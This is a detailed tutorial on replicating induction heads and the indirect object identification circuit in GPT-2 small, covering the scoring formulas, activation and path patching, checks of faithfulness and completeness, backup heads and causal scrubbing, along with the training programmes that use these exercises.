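# Learning interpretability research by replicating induction heads and the indirect object identification circuit

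## What learners replicate, and where the practice comes from

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the algorithm that a trained neural network's components carry out to produce its outputs. Newcomers often begin by reproducing two published findings about small language models. The first is the induction head, a mechanism that continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The second is a mechanism for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary".

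The learner loads the model, measures what its components do on suitable prompts, and compares the measurements with the published ones. Having a known answer helps because experiments in this field are easy to run but hard to interpret. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI finding, made roughly this point in a 2022 call for applicants: a researcher can rerun a model with only one feature of the input changed, but the field knows little about what structures to expect inside. So a beginner who gets a confusing result on an unexplained behaviour has too many possible causes to consider. The code may have a bug, the prompts may be bad, the method may not suit the question, or the model may have no tidy mechanism to find. Replicating a published result mostly rules out the last possibility. If the published work places the final step of the task in layers 9 and 10, and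 the learner's plot places it in layer 3, the fault is almost certainly in the learner's code or prompts.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token position it predicts the next token. Both exercises rely on the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture.

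At each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer then reads the vector and adds its own output to it. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because the residual stream is a sum, a learner can split a logit into contributions and ask how much each component added to the score for "Mary". (A normalisation step just before the final matrix complicates the bookkeeping.)

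Two kinds of component write to the stream. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately, while attention heads are the only components that move information from earlier positions to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head's usual label gives its layer and then its number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

A head does two separable jobs. It settles which positions to read from, and it settles what to carry over from them. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

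$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern, and they sum to one for each $i$. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$, and a closer match gets a larger weight. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the result, but they don't affect where it attends. Much of the work in both replications is studying these two halves of a head separately.

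A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that a researcher claims is responsible for one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which reported the IOI circuit, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them, so a circuit is a subgraph. Wang and colleagues note that this is coarser than an earlier definition from work on vision models, in which the nodes were features, meaning interpretable directions in the model's internal space. A single attention head can carry many features, and some newer methods have gone back to using features as nodes.

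### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in very small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, these heads make the model more likely to predict B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model favours "sat".

Two heads in different layers produce this. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at the first "sat" then records that the previous token was "cat". The later one is the induction head. At the second "cat", its query matches keys that encode "cat" as the previous token, so it attends to the first "sat". It then copies "sat" into the residual stream at the current position, which raises the logit for "sat".

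An induction head must be in a later layer than the head it relies on. Without information from an earlier layer, a head could match the second "cat" to the first, because the tokens are the same, but it could not find the position after the first "cat". This is why one-layer models have no induction heads. It is also most learners' first example of composition, in which one head uses another head's output.

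The rule works whatever A and B are, so it can be tested on random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of such tokens. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it the first time and raise that following token's logit. Using random tokens rules out the explanation that the model is relying on common phrases from its training data. Heads meet the definition to varying degrees, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset that scores far above chance.

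"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also makes a much larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which the paper measures as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. The evidence comes from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads (an ablation removes a component's contribution). The paper rates this evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. The beginner's exercise reproduces only the two-head mechanism, so finding the right heads in a small model gives a learner no new evidence for or against the larger claim.

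### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted a behaviour that occurs in ordinary language but can be described by a simple algorithm. Each of their sentences opens with a clause containing two names, and the main clause repeats one of them. The repeated name is the subject, and its two occurrences are labelled S1 and S2. The other name is the indirect object (IO), and the last position in the prompt is END. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other.

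On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns some probability to words other than the two names.

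The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose contains 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence, the computation starts at S2, the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend to S1, the earlier occurrence, and write its position. Induction heads get the same information by the route described above. Previous-token heads have already recorded "John" at the word after S1, "went", and the induction heads attend from S2 to that word.

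A learner who has just finished the first exercise may find the role of induction heads in the IOI circuit odd. At the second "John", a typical induction head would promote "went" as the next word, which would not help the model choose a name several words later. In the IOI circuit, the output of these heads instead signals that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues concluded that a component's main known function may not be its only one. They did not work out how the induction heads produce the positional signal, so a learner who gets stuck at that step has not missed an explanation in the paper.

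Next, four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) at END attend to S2 and move what the earlier heads wrote there to END, where it changes the queries of later heads. They move two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. The positional signal has the greater effect.

The S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Without that change, the name movers would attend to any of the names in the sentence and copy it to the output. The S-inhibition heads steer them away from both occurrences of "John", so they put most of their attention on "Mary", 0.59 on average across the dataset, and raise its logit. Name movers generally copy whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less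 than 20% for an average head.

Two further classes fit the three-step algorithm less well. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident and so avoids high loss when they are wrong, but they don't test this. Eight backup name movers, mostly inactive in this task, take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the regular ones. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token classes together contain the remaining nine heads.

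The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs untouched in their main experiments. In early checks, they found that GPT-2 small could not do the task without the first MLP. It could still do the task with any one of the later MLPs removed, but not with all of them removed together. The circuit therefore describes how information about names moves between positions, but much less of what happens to that information at each position.

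### How the findings became exercises

When the IOI paper appeared, there were so few worked examples that teachers had little choice about which to use. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Neel Nanda, who had co-written both of the induction-head papers, called it "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

Redwood Research was already planning to use both findings this way when it recruited for REMIX in the autumn of 2022. It describes REMIX as a month-long coordinated research programme, first held in the winter of 2022–23. Redwood expected 30 to 50 participants to work in Berkeley, explaining new behaviours of language models as it had done in its own studies of induction heads, IOI and a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It hoped to learn whether its findings applied to other models and tasks, to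 see how good the existing techniques were, and to find people to hire.

Replication was part of the training, which took up the first week. The call gives an approximate timetable. Participants would learn the software on Monday, replicate results about induction heads in a small language model on Tuesday, and study the same heads on Wednesday with causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing a proposed explanation. They would replicate results on the parentheses model on Thursday and "some of" the IOI results on Friday. After that week, they would do research in small groups. The plan therefore set aside three days for replication, including one for IOI, in a programme lasting a month or more. Redwood's later description of the programme doesn't include how much of the plan participants completed.

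In the same call, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who co-wrote the IOI paper, cautioned that the team had picked these behaviours because they looked easy to interpret. He suspected that most tasks don't have a simple algorithm behind them. When Redwood first tried to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects. Easy cases suit a first exercise, but they may not be typical of what goes on inside a language model.

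Many learners now come to these exercises through ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp that also publishes its materials free for self-study. Redwood modelled REMIX's training week on MLAB, its earlier machine-learning bootcamp, with pair programming and a prepared curriculum. ARENA also drew on MLAB. O'Rourke and McDougall, reporting on ARENA's second run, list it as a source for their curriculum, along with Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and feedback from the first run. Much of ARENA's interpretability chapter came from Nanda's open-source material.

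In ARENA's set 1.1, learners build a transformer from scratch, and set 1.2 introduces mechanistic interpretability through induction heads. IOI is set 1.4.1, in a section called "Circuits". Set 1.4.2 took its present form in early 2026, when ARENA split a long set of sparse autoencoder exercises in two. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret. Set 1.4.2 covers circuits whose nodes are such features and ends with attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt.

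It is not entirely clear whether learners are expected to do the IOI set, despite its prominence. The in-person course covers both induction heads and IOI. ARENA lists them among the material for its May and June 2026 run and again in its call for the autumn run, which offers the IOI replication as a sample of course material. The guidance for people studying alone is mixed. According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, the README file in ARENA's code repository marks everything in the chapter after the first two sets as optional, while the course website does not mark any set as required or optional. The post adds that the README may be out of date. *Unit 2* of BlueDot Impact's online version of the course lists induction heads among the main resources and IOI among the optional ones.

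Induction heads seem to be core material and IOI a recommended extra, as nothing later in the course seems to depend on IOI. When ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, announced the 2026 material, he recommended 1.1 as preparation for all the new sets and 1.2 as useful preparation for some. He said there were no other dependencies, so a learner can go straight from induction heads to attribution graphs.

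## Reproducing the two findings step by step

### Finding induction heads

In the first exercise, the learner draws a block of random tokens, feeds the model two copies in a row, and looks for heads that use the first copy to predict the second. Olsson and colleagues used blocks of 25 tokens, repeated them four times, and left out the most and least common tokens. Later papers use the same method with small changes. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses 50 random tokens, as does *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), which applies the test to a model that handles both speech and text.

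A start-of-sequence token should go before the first block. Olsson and colleagues found that without it, some heads that attend like induction heads on ordinary text get abnormally low scores.

Comparing the model's loss on the two copies is a useful check before scoring any head. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nothing in the first copy predicts its next token, so the loss there has to be high. If the code draws tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, no model's expected average loss can be below ln 50,257, or about 10.8. In the second copy, the loss should fall sharply. Patel, a learner who replicated the finding on GPT-2 small with 32-token blocks, got an average loss of 0.71 there. The drop begins at the second token of the second copy, because the model can't detect the repeat until one token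 has recurred. If the loss stays high, the code has probably drawn two different blocks, or the model has only one layer.

The scoring itself is easy to get wrong by one position. Take a 50-token block and count positions from zero. Position 60 holds the same token as position 10, and the token that followed it the first time is at position 11. An induction head at position 60 should therefore attend to position 11, which is 49 positions back. A head that attends 50 positions back, to position 10, has found the earlier copy of the token itself, and that makes it a duplicate-token head. For a block of length $N$, the induction score of a head with attention pattern $A$ is

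$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{q=N}^{2N-2} A_{q,\;q-N+1}$$

A start token moves every position along by one but leaves the offset alone.

The score should measure attention to position 11, the token that induction would suggest comes next. Olsson and colleagues include this in their definition elsewhere, but they describe the score as attention to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which literally means position 9.

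Patel's first version contained this kind of error. Patel announced that the code had recovered "5/5" of the known induction heads in GPT-2 small, and realised two hours later, only when trying to explain a worked example in the project's README, that it measured attention at offset $N$ instead of $N-1$. The automated tests had passed because Patel had written them to the same wrong formula. The post doesn't give the scores from the faulty version, so it is unclear how a measure of duplicate-token attention produced the right five heads. Since it did, a list of heads matching the published one is weak evidence that the code is right. Working through one position by hand is a better check, as is the test Patel later added, which feeds in attention concentrated at the wrong offset and requires a score of zero.

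With the formula corrected, the five heads had the highest scores: 5.5 (0.93), 7.10 (0.90), 6.9 (0.89), 5.1 (0.86) and 7.2 (0.81). The next head, 10.7, scored 0.55. A learner using GPT-2 small should get scores within a few percent of these, depending on the random seed. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that in two-layer attention-only models, the first layer held the previous-token heads and the second held the induction heads, in many cases only one of each.

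The score measures only attention, but an induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* does not test for this, on the grounds that a high attention score is specific enough. That seems fine for the top five heads but riskier for lower-ranked ones. Head 10.7, sixth in Patel's ranking, is one of the negative name movers from the IOI circuit, and Wang and colleagues found that those heads also lower the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences. To check a head, the learner multiplies its output by the model's final matrix and sees whether the attended token's logit goes up.

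The last step is to ablate the heads. When Patel set the outputs of all five induction heads to zero, the loss on the second copy rose from 0.71 to 5.31. Zeroing five other heads, from layers 8, 9 and 11, raised it only to 0.91. Patel had first taken the comparison heads from layers 0 to 2, but zeroing those raised the loss by 553%, nearly as much as zeroing the induction heads, because later heads depend on the early layers' output. A stricter comparison would use low-scoring heads from layers 5 to 7, where the induction heads are.

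In a full ablation, everything after the missing head changes, including where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which saves the attention patterns from a normal run and forces the model to reuse them. This would hide the contribution of a previous-token head, which helps induction by changing where a later head attends. A learner who wants to see both heads of the mechanism needs a full ablation.

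### Writing IOI prompts and choosing a metric

The IOI replication has more stages. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, finds a rough version of the circuit with general-purpose techniques. Path patching, Wang and colleagues' method, then shows how the parts connect.

The notebook uses four sentences, each in two versions. One pair is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to". Each name is the right answer in one version, so the right answer is the first name mentioned in one and the second in the other. This cancels preferences unrelated to the task. In GPT-2 small, for instance, a bias in the final normalisation step favours "John" over "Mary" by about one logit. Wang and colleagues achieved the same balance on a larger scale by swapping the order of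 the names in each of their templates and drawing the names from a list of 100.

Every name should be a single token, and the prompts should all have the same number of tokens. Otherwise position 10 can be the repeated name in one prompt and a comma in another, and any plot that averages over prompts will mix the two. GPT-2 also treats " Mary" with a leading space as a different token from "Mary", so code that looks up the answer without the space reads the wrong logit. Printing the prompts as lists of tokens reveals both problems.

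The metric should be the logit difference. It equals the difference between the two names' log-probabilities, and it isn't affected by anything that makes names in general more or less likely. On the notebook's eight prompts, it ranges from 1.72 to 5.77, with a mean of 3.55. A mean near zero usually points to a mistake in the prompts or answer tokens, and a mean near −3.5 suggests that the code has swapped the two names.

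GPT-2 small can score much lower under a different metric. It preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on 300 IOI prompts and incorrectly describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues found. The two figures measure different things. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate three tokens, took the first word, and counted a success only if that word was the indirect object's name. A continuation starting with "the" or "them" therefore counts as a failure, even if the model strongly prefers "Mary" to "John".

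Their failures are also concentrated in the prompts where the object was "the keys". Of those 45 prompts, 42 failed, compared with 19 of the other 255. The criterion doesn't show whether GPT-2 predicted the wrong name on those prompts or some other word. The second explanation is plausible because "the keys to the" is a common phrase, and computing the logit difference on those 45 prompts would settle it. Before comparing a replication with a published accuracy, it helps to check that both use the same criterion.

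### Attributing the answer to individual heads

The next step is to split the logit difference into the amounts that each head writes directly, which is called direct logit attribution. If $h_{\text{END}}$ is a head's output at the last position, after subtracting its mean, then

$$\text{attribution}(h) = \frac{h_{\text{END}}}{\sigma}\cdot\big(W_U[\text{IO}] - W_U[\text{S}]\big)$$

Here $W_U[\text{IO}]$ and $W_U[\text{S}]$ are the unembedding vectors of the two names, meaning the parts of the final matrix that produce their logits, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the final normalisation step divides the residual stream on that prompt. (The formula assumes that the step's learned weights are already part of $W_U$, as they are when the notebook loads the model.)

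Applying the same projection to the whole final residual stream is a good test of the code at this point. The result should equal the model's actual logit difference, averaged over the matched pairs. In the notebook, both figures are 3.552. If they differ, the usual cause is a missing $\sigma$.

Layer by layer, the attribution stays near zero until layer 7. Almost all of the logit difference then comes from attention layer 9, and attention layers 10 and 11 reduce it. Head by head, 9.6 and 9.9 stand out as positive, with 9.9 contributing 2.99. The third name mover, 10.0, is less conspicuous. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are strongly negative. These negative heads are part of the published result, though many people seeing the plot for the first time think they look like a bug. A learner who plots absolute values or only the top positive heads will miss them.

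Attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output. The S-inhibition heads act indirectly, by changing where the name mover heads attend, so they barely show up in the attribution plot and you need an intervention to find them.

### Patching activations

Activation patching uses two runs of the model. The clean run is on a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted run is on its partner, in which "Mary" gives the bag. The experimenter copies one activation from one run into the other, lets the model finish, and measures how far the output moves. Both runs keep the clean prompt's answer as the right one, so the corrupted logit difference in TransformerLens' example is −3.55, the mirror image of the clean one. The usual score is

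$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5, the corrupted one is −3.5, and restoring one head's clean output raises the corrupted difference to 0.7. The score is 4.2 / 7 = 0.6, so that head recovers 60% of the gap. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible and don't indicate a bug.

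The direction of the patch affects how to interpret the results. The notebook restores clean activations in a corrupted run to test whether a component is enough to recover the answer, while Wang and colleagues insert corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. If two heads do the same job, restoring either one may recover much of the answer while corrupting either one does little damage, so the two plots may differ. The scale is also reversed, and the formula gives 1 for a component that makes no difference when corrupted activations are inserted into a clean run. Learners who compare their plot with a published one that patches in the other direction can easily conclude that their code is wrong.

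It is best to start by patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position. Up to about layer 7, only the S2 position matters, as expected, since S2 is the only token that differs between the two prompts. In layers 7 and 8 the information moves to END, and after that only END matters. An effect at any other position usually means that the prompts are misaligned. Patching attention and MLP layers separately shows that attention accounts for most of the effect. The exception is the first MLP layer, which matters at S2. According to the notebook, GPT-2 small may use this layer as an extension of its token embedding on any task, in which case you can learn little about IOI in particular from this result.

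Patching single heads then picks out three groups:

- Early heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, which act at S2.
- Middle heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with 7.3 weaker, which carry information from S2 to END.
- Late heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10, which act at END.

(The notebook's text mistakenly calls 5.5 "5.0" in one place.) You can also patch only a head's attention pattern, or only its value vectors, which hold the information it carries from each position. The pattern accounts for the effect in the early and late groups, so changing the prompt changes where those heads attend. In the middle group the values account for it, so changing the prompt changes the information those heads pick up.

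The choice of corrupted prompt limits what patching can reveal. Both prompts in a pair contain two names and should be completed with a name, so patching between them cannot find the components that recognise names or make the model predict a name next.

### Tracing the connections with path patching

Activation patching finds components that matter but not how they connect. If patching head 8.6 changes the answer, it could be writing to the output itself or passing something to a name mover. Path patching separates the two by changing only what one head, the sender, contributes directly to chosen receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues paired each IOI sentence with a new one that has three unrelated names in place of the original two, so that no name repeats. The method takes four runs:

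1. Run the model on the new sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save every head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from run 1 and freeze every other head at its output from run 2, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Record what each receiver would get.
4. Run the original sentence once more. Overwrite the receivers with the values from run 3, let everything else compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

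The freezing in run 3 blocks indirect routes through other heads. Without it, the S-inhibition heads would appear to write directly to the logits, because the measurement would include their effect on the name movers. Freezing the MLPs as well would block too much, since Wang and colleagues count a route through MLPs as direct. They averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, so a learner who uses only a handful should expect noisier plots.

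The search starts at the output and works backwards, with the heads from each stage becoming the receivers for the next.

| Receiver | Sender's position | Heads that stand out | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; also 10.7, 11.10 with the opposite sign | IO |
| Queries of the name movers | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S2 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 0.1, 3.0 | S1 |
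| Values of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 5.5, 6.9 | The token after S1 |
| Keys of the induction heads | The token after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 | The previous token |

At each stage, patching a helpful head lowers the logit difference. At the second stage, the learner has to choose whether to patch the name movers' queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues chose the queries, reasoning that the values just copy names and that the keys at the indirect object come too early in the sentence to contain much information about the task. At the third stage, the S-inhibition heads' values matter most, though patching their keys reveals three weaker heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) with less tidy attention patterns.

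The code from the first exercise gives an independent check on the last three rows. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated blocks of 100 random tokens, so the induction offset was 99 and the duplicate-token offset was 100. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest previous-token scores in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for duplicate tokens. Head 0.10 did not show up on this test. Three of the five induction heads that Patel found (5.1, 7.2 and 7.10) are not in the IOI circuit, and it isn't known why the circuit includes some induction heads and not others.

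With the S-inhibition heads located, a learner can go one step further and separate the two signals they carry. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences, in which the position of the first "John", the identity of the repeated name, or both were different. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

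where each $S$ is 1 if that signal is intact and −1 if it points to the other name, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is unrelated. Reversing both signals took the measured value from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model chose the wrong name about as firmly as it had chosen the right one.

### Reading attention patterns and testing for copying

Attention patterns are easy to plot but also easy to over-interpret, because they show only which position a head reads from. On IOI prompts, the name movers should attend from END mostly to the indirect object, and the S-inhibition heads should attend from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. By layer 7, though, the residual stream at S2 holds much more than the word "John". The S-inhibition heads mainly take from it the position of S1, a token they don't attend to directly.

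The claim that name movers copy names needs a separate test, which Wang and colleagues ran by simulating full attention to a name. To reproduce it, the learner takes the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP, multiplies it by the head's $W_O W_V$, converts the result to logits and checks whether the name is in the top five. It should be there over 95% of the time for all three name movers, matching the published rate. For the negative name movers, the learner flips the sign of the matrix first, and the score should be about 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Starting from the raw token embedding instead may give misleadingly low scores if later layers mostly read names from the first MLP's output.

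A second test, run on ordinary prompts, plots how much a name mover attends to each name against how strongly it writes in that name's direction. Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 across 500 samples. Ablating a name mover is a poor substitute for either test because backup heads make up for most of the loss.

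## Checking the circuit, and what a matching result does not show

### Three tests of a circuit

A learner who has found every head in the published circuit still doesn't know whether those heads can do the task alone, or whether the model also relies on others. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests, all based on $F(C)$, the average logit difference over IOI prompts when every attention head outside a set $C$ is ablated. For the whole model $M$, $F(M)$ is 3.56.

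Faithfulness is the gap between the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the 26-head circuit the gap is 0.46, so the circuit alone keeps 87% of the logit difference.

A circuit with important parts missing can also score well. Wang and colleagues tested a 13-head version without backup or negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1. Leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference, which probably offsets the decrease from the other omissions.

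Completeness is meant to catch missing parts. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but leaves out half of what the model does. To detect this, the experimenter ablates the same heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and compares what remains:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \quad \text{should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

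If $K$ is the entire known mechanism, removing it makes the circuit fail, but the model still does the task using the other mechanism, so the gap between their performance is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has a good interpretation of them. The 13-head version did about as badly on the greedy search and also failed the two easier tests. The extra heads therefore make the circuit more complete, but the 26-head circuit still falls well short of the criterion.

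Minimality asks whether each head $v$ belongs in the circuit. A head passes if there is some set $K$ of other circuit heads for which this score is high:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ allows for redundancy, since ablating one name mover has little effect while the others still work. Every head passed, but the test was lenient. The smallest scores were around 1% of the original logit difference, or 0.04, and the experimenter may choose whichever $K$ makes a head look most important.

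### What to put in an ablated head's place

All three scores depend on what replaces the ablated heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues found that setting the outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They used mean ablation instead, but at first averaged over the wrong prompts.

An early version of the IOI ablation replaced each head's output with its average over IOI prompts from the same template. For a duplicate-token head, this average doesn't identify the repeated name, because the names differ from prompt to prompt. But every IOI prompt repeats some name, so the average still indicates that a name was repeated. Later heads could use that information, so ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to do almost no harm.

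The solution was to average over the three-name prompts that path patching also uses, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so their average contains no information about a repeated name. Mean ablation doesn't remove information that all the reference prompts share. A learner can see this by running the ablation with both sets of prompts and comparing the results.

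Even with suitable prompts, the score depends on whether activations are replaced with an average or with an activation from a single prompt (resample ablation). Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the published circuit both ways in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. The circuit scored 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with resampling, so a learner who gets a score near 0.644 may not have a bug.

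### Backup heads and apparent self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They found the eight backup name movers by repeating path patching with those three heads ablated.

Four of the eight, heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, behave much like regular name movers. Of the others, 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names about equally, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively. The negative name movers also opposed the right answer less, and 10.7 began to support it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

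Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later heads always respond to the name movers' output, and that ablation only exposes this response. On this account, the term "self-repair" wrongly suggests that the model reacts to damage.

Their test varies the strength of the intervention, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 keep their normal output. At $\lambda = -1$ they get their output from the same prompt with the two names swapped, and at $\lambda = 0$ they get the midpoint, which favours neither name. If a later head switches on only after a failure, its contribution to the answer should stay flat and then jump. If it responds all along, its contribution should follow a straight line:

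$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues ran 300 prompt pairs at each strength and looked at ten heads in layers 10 and 11, where a change in layer 9 can have an effect. (The ten include 11.6, which they label a backup name mover although it isn't among the original eight.) Seven of the heads responded linearly, all with negative slopes, meaning they help the right answer more as the name movers help it less. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest, 11.2, had −0.13. On these figures, most of the apparent repair comes from 10.7, a negative name mover, suppressing the right answer less strongly. Backup heads taking over the copying account for much less of it.

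The results for the other three heads were less tidy. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, although both are among the backups that most resemble name movers. The response of the second negative name mover, 11.10, followed a curve, which straightened when Ahmad and colleagues included 10.7 in the swap.

The evidence is strong for 10.7 and weaker for the heads with small slopes. When Ahmad and colleagues left the unmodified run out of the fit, two of the heads no longer passed their significance test, and a head that the swap cannot affect began to pass. They also left the third name mover, 10.0, out of the swap, so their ablation differed slightly from the original. But on either account, the drop after ablating a name mover understates what that head contributes in a normal run.

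### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether its heads are sufficient, but not whether the account of what they pass to one another is right. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test that too. Any explanation of a network implies that some activations can be replaced with those from a different input without changing the behaviour. For example, if a head at S2 passes on only the position of S1, its output from any other prompt with S1 in that position should work equally well. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that should be harmless if the explanation is right, using randomly chosen inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

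One of the IOI paper's authors later applied causal scrubbing to the circuit. The first version of the test kept only the published connections between heads, but didn't restrict what the MLPs along those routes could pass on. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points across prompts. The second version allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, and required the name movers to get their keys and values from the first MLP at the two names' positions. The scrubbed model then kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points. Because results varied this much, the scrubbed model probably preferred the wrong name on many prompts in both versions. Resampling is a stricter test than averaging, which may explain part of the drop from 87%.

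The simple account of induction heads did no better. Redwood studied a two-layer attention-only model on tokens where induction is useful. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and Redwood measured how much of that increase each explanation could recover. The simple account claims that an induction head's values come only from the token it attends to, its queries only from the current token, and its keys only from the previous-token head. Imposing these claims separately recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the increase, respectively, while imposing all three together recovered 35%.

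A looser account, which allows the queries and keys to depend on the last three tokens and other first-layer heads to contribute, recovered 86%. Induction heads in that model apparently match more than one token of context. The beginner's exercise cannot reveal this because it uses a repeated random block, where the tokens before a matching token also match.

### Prompts that repeat both names

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher logit on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary IOI prompts, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. A control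 that mentioned John a third time instead had an error rate of only 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors.

This is good evidence that detecting repeats matters. But the model still chose correctly on more than three quarters of these prompts, even though the three-step algorithm would cross out both names and leave no answer. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found the prompts without knowing the circuit.

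They tested only the full model this way. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit too, on 200 prompts of each type:

| Prompt type | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Indirect object appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
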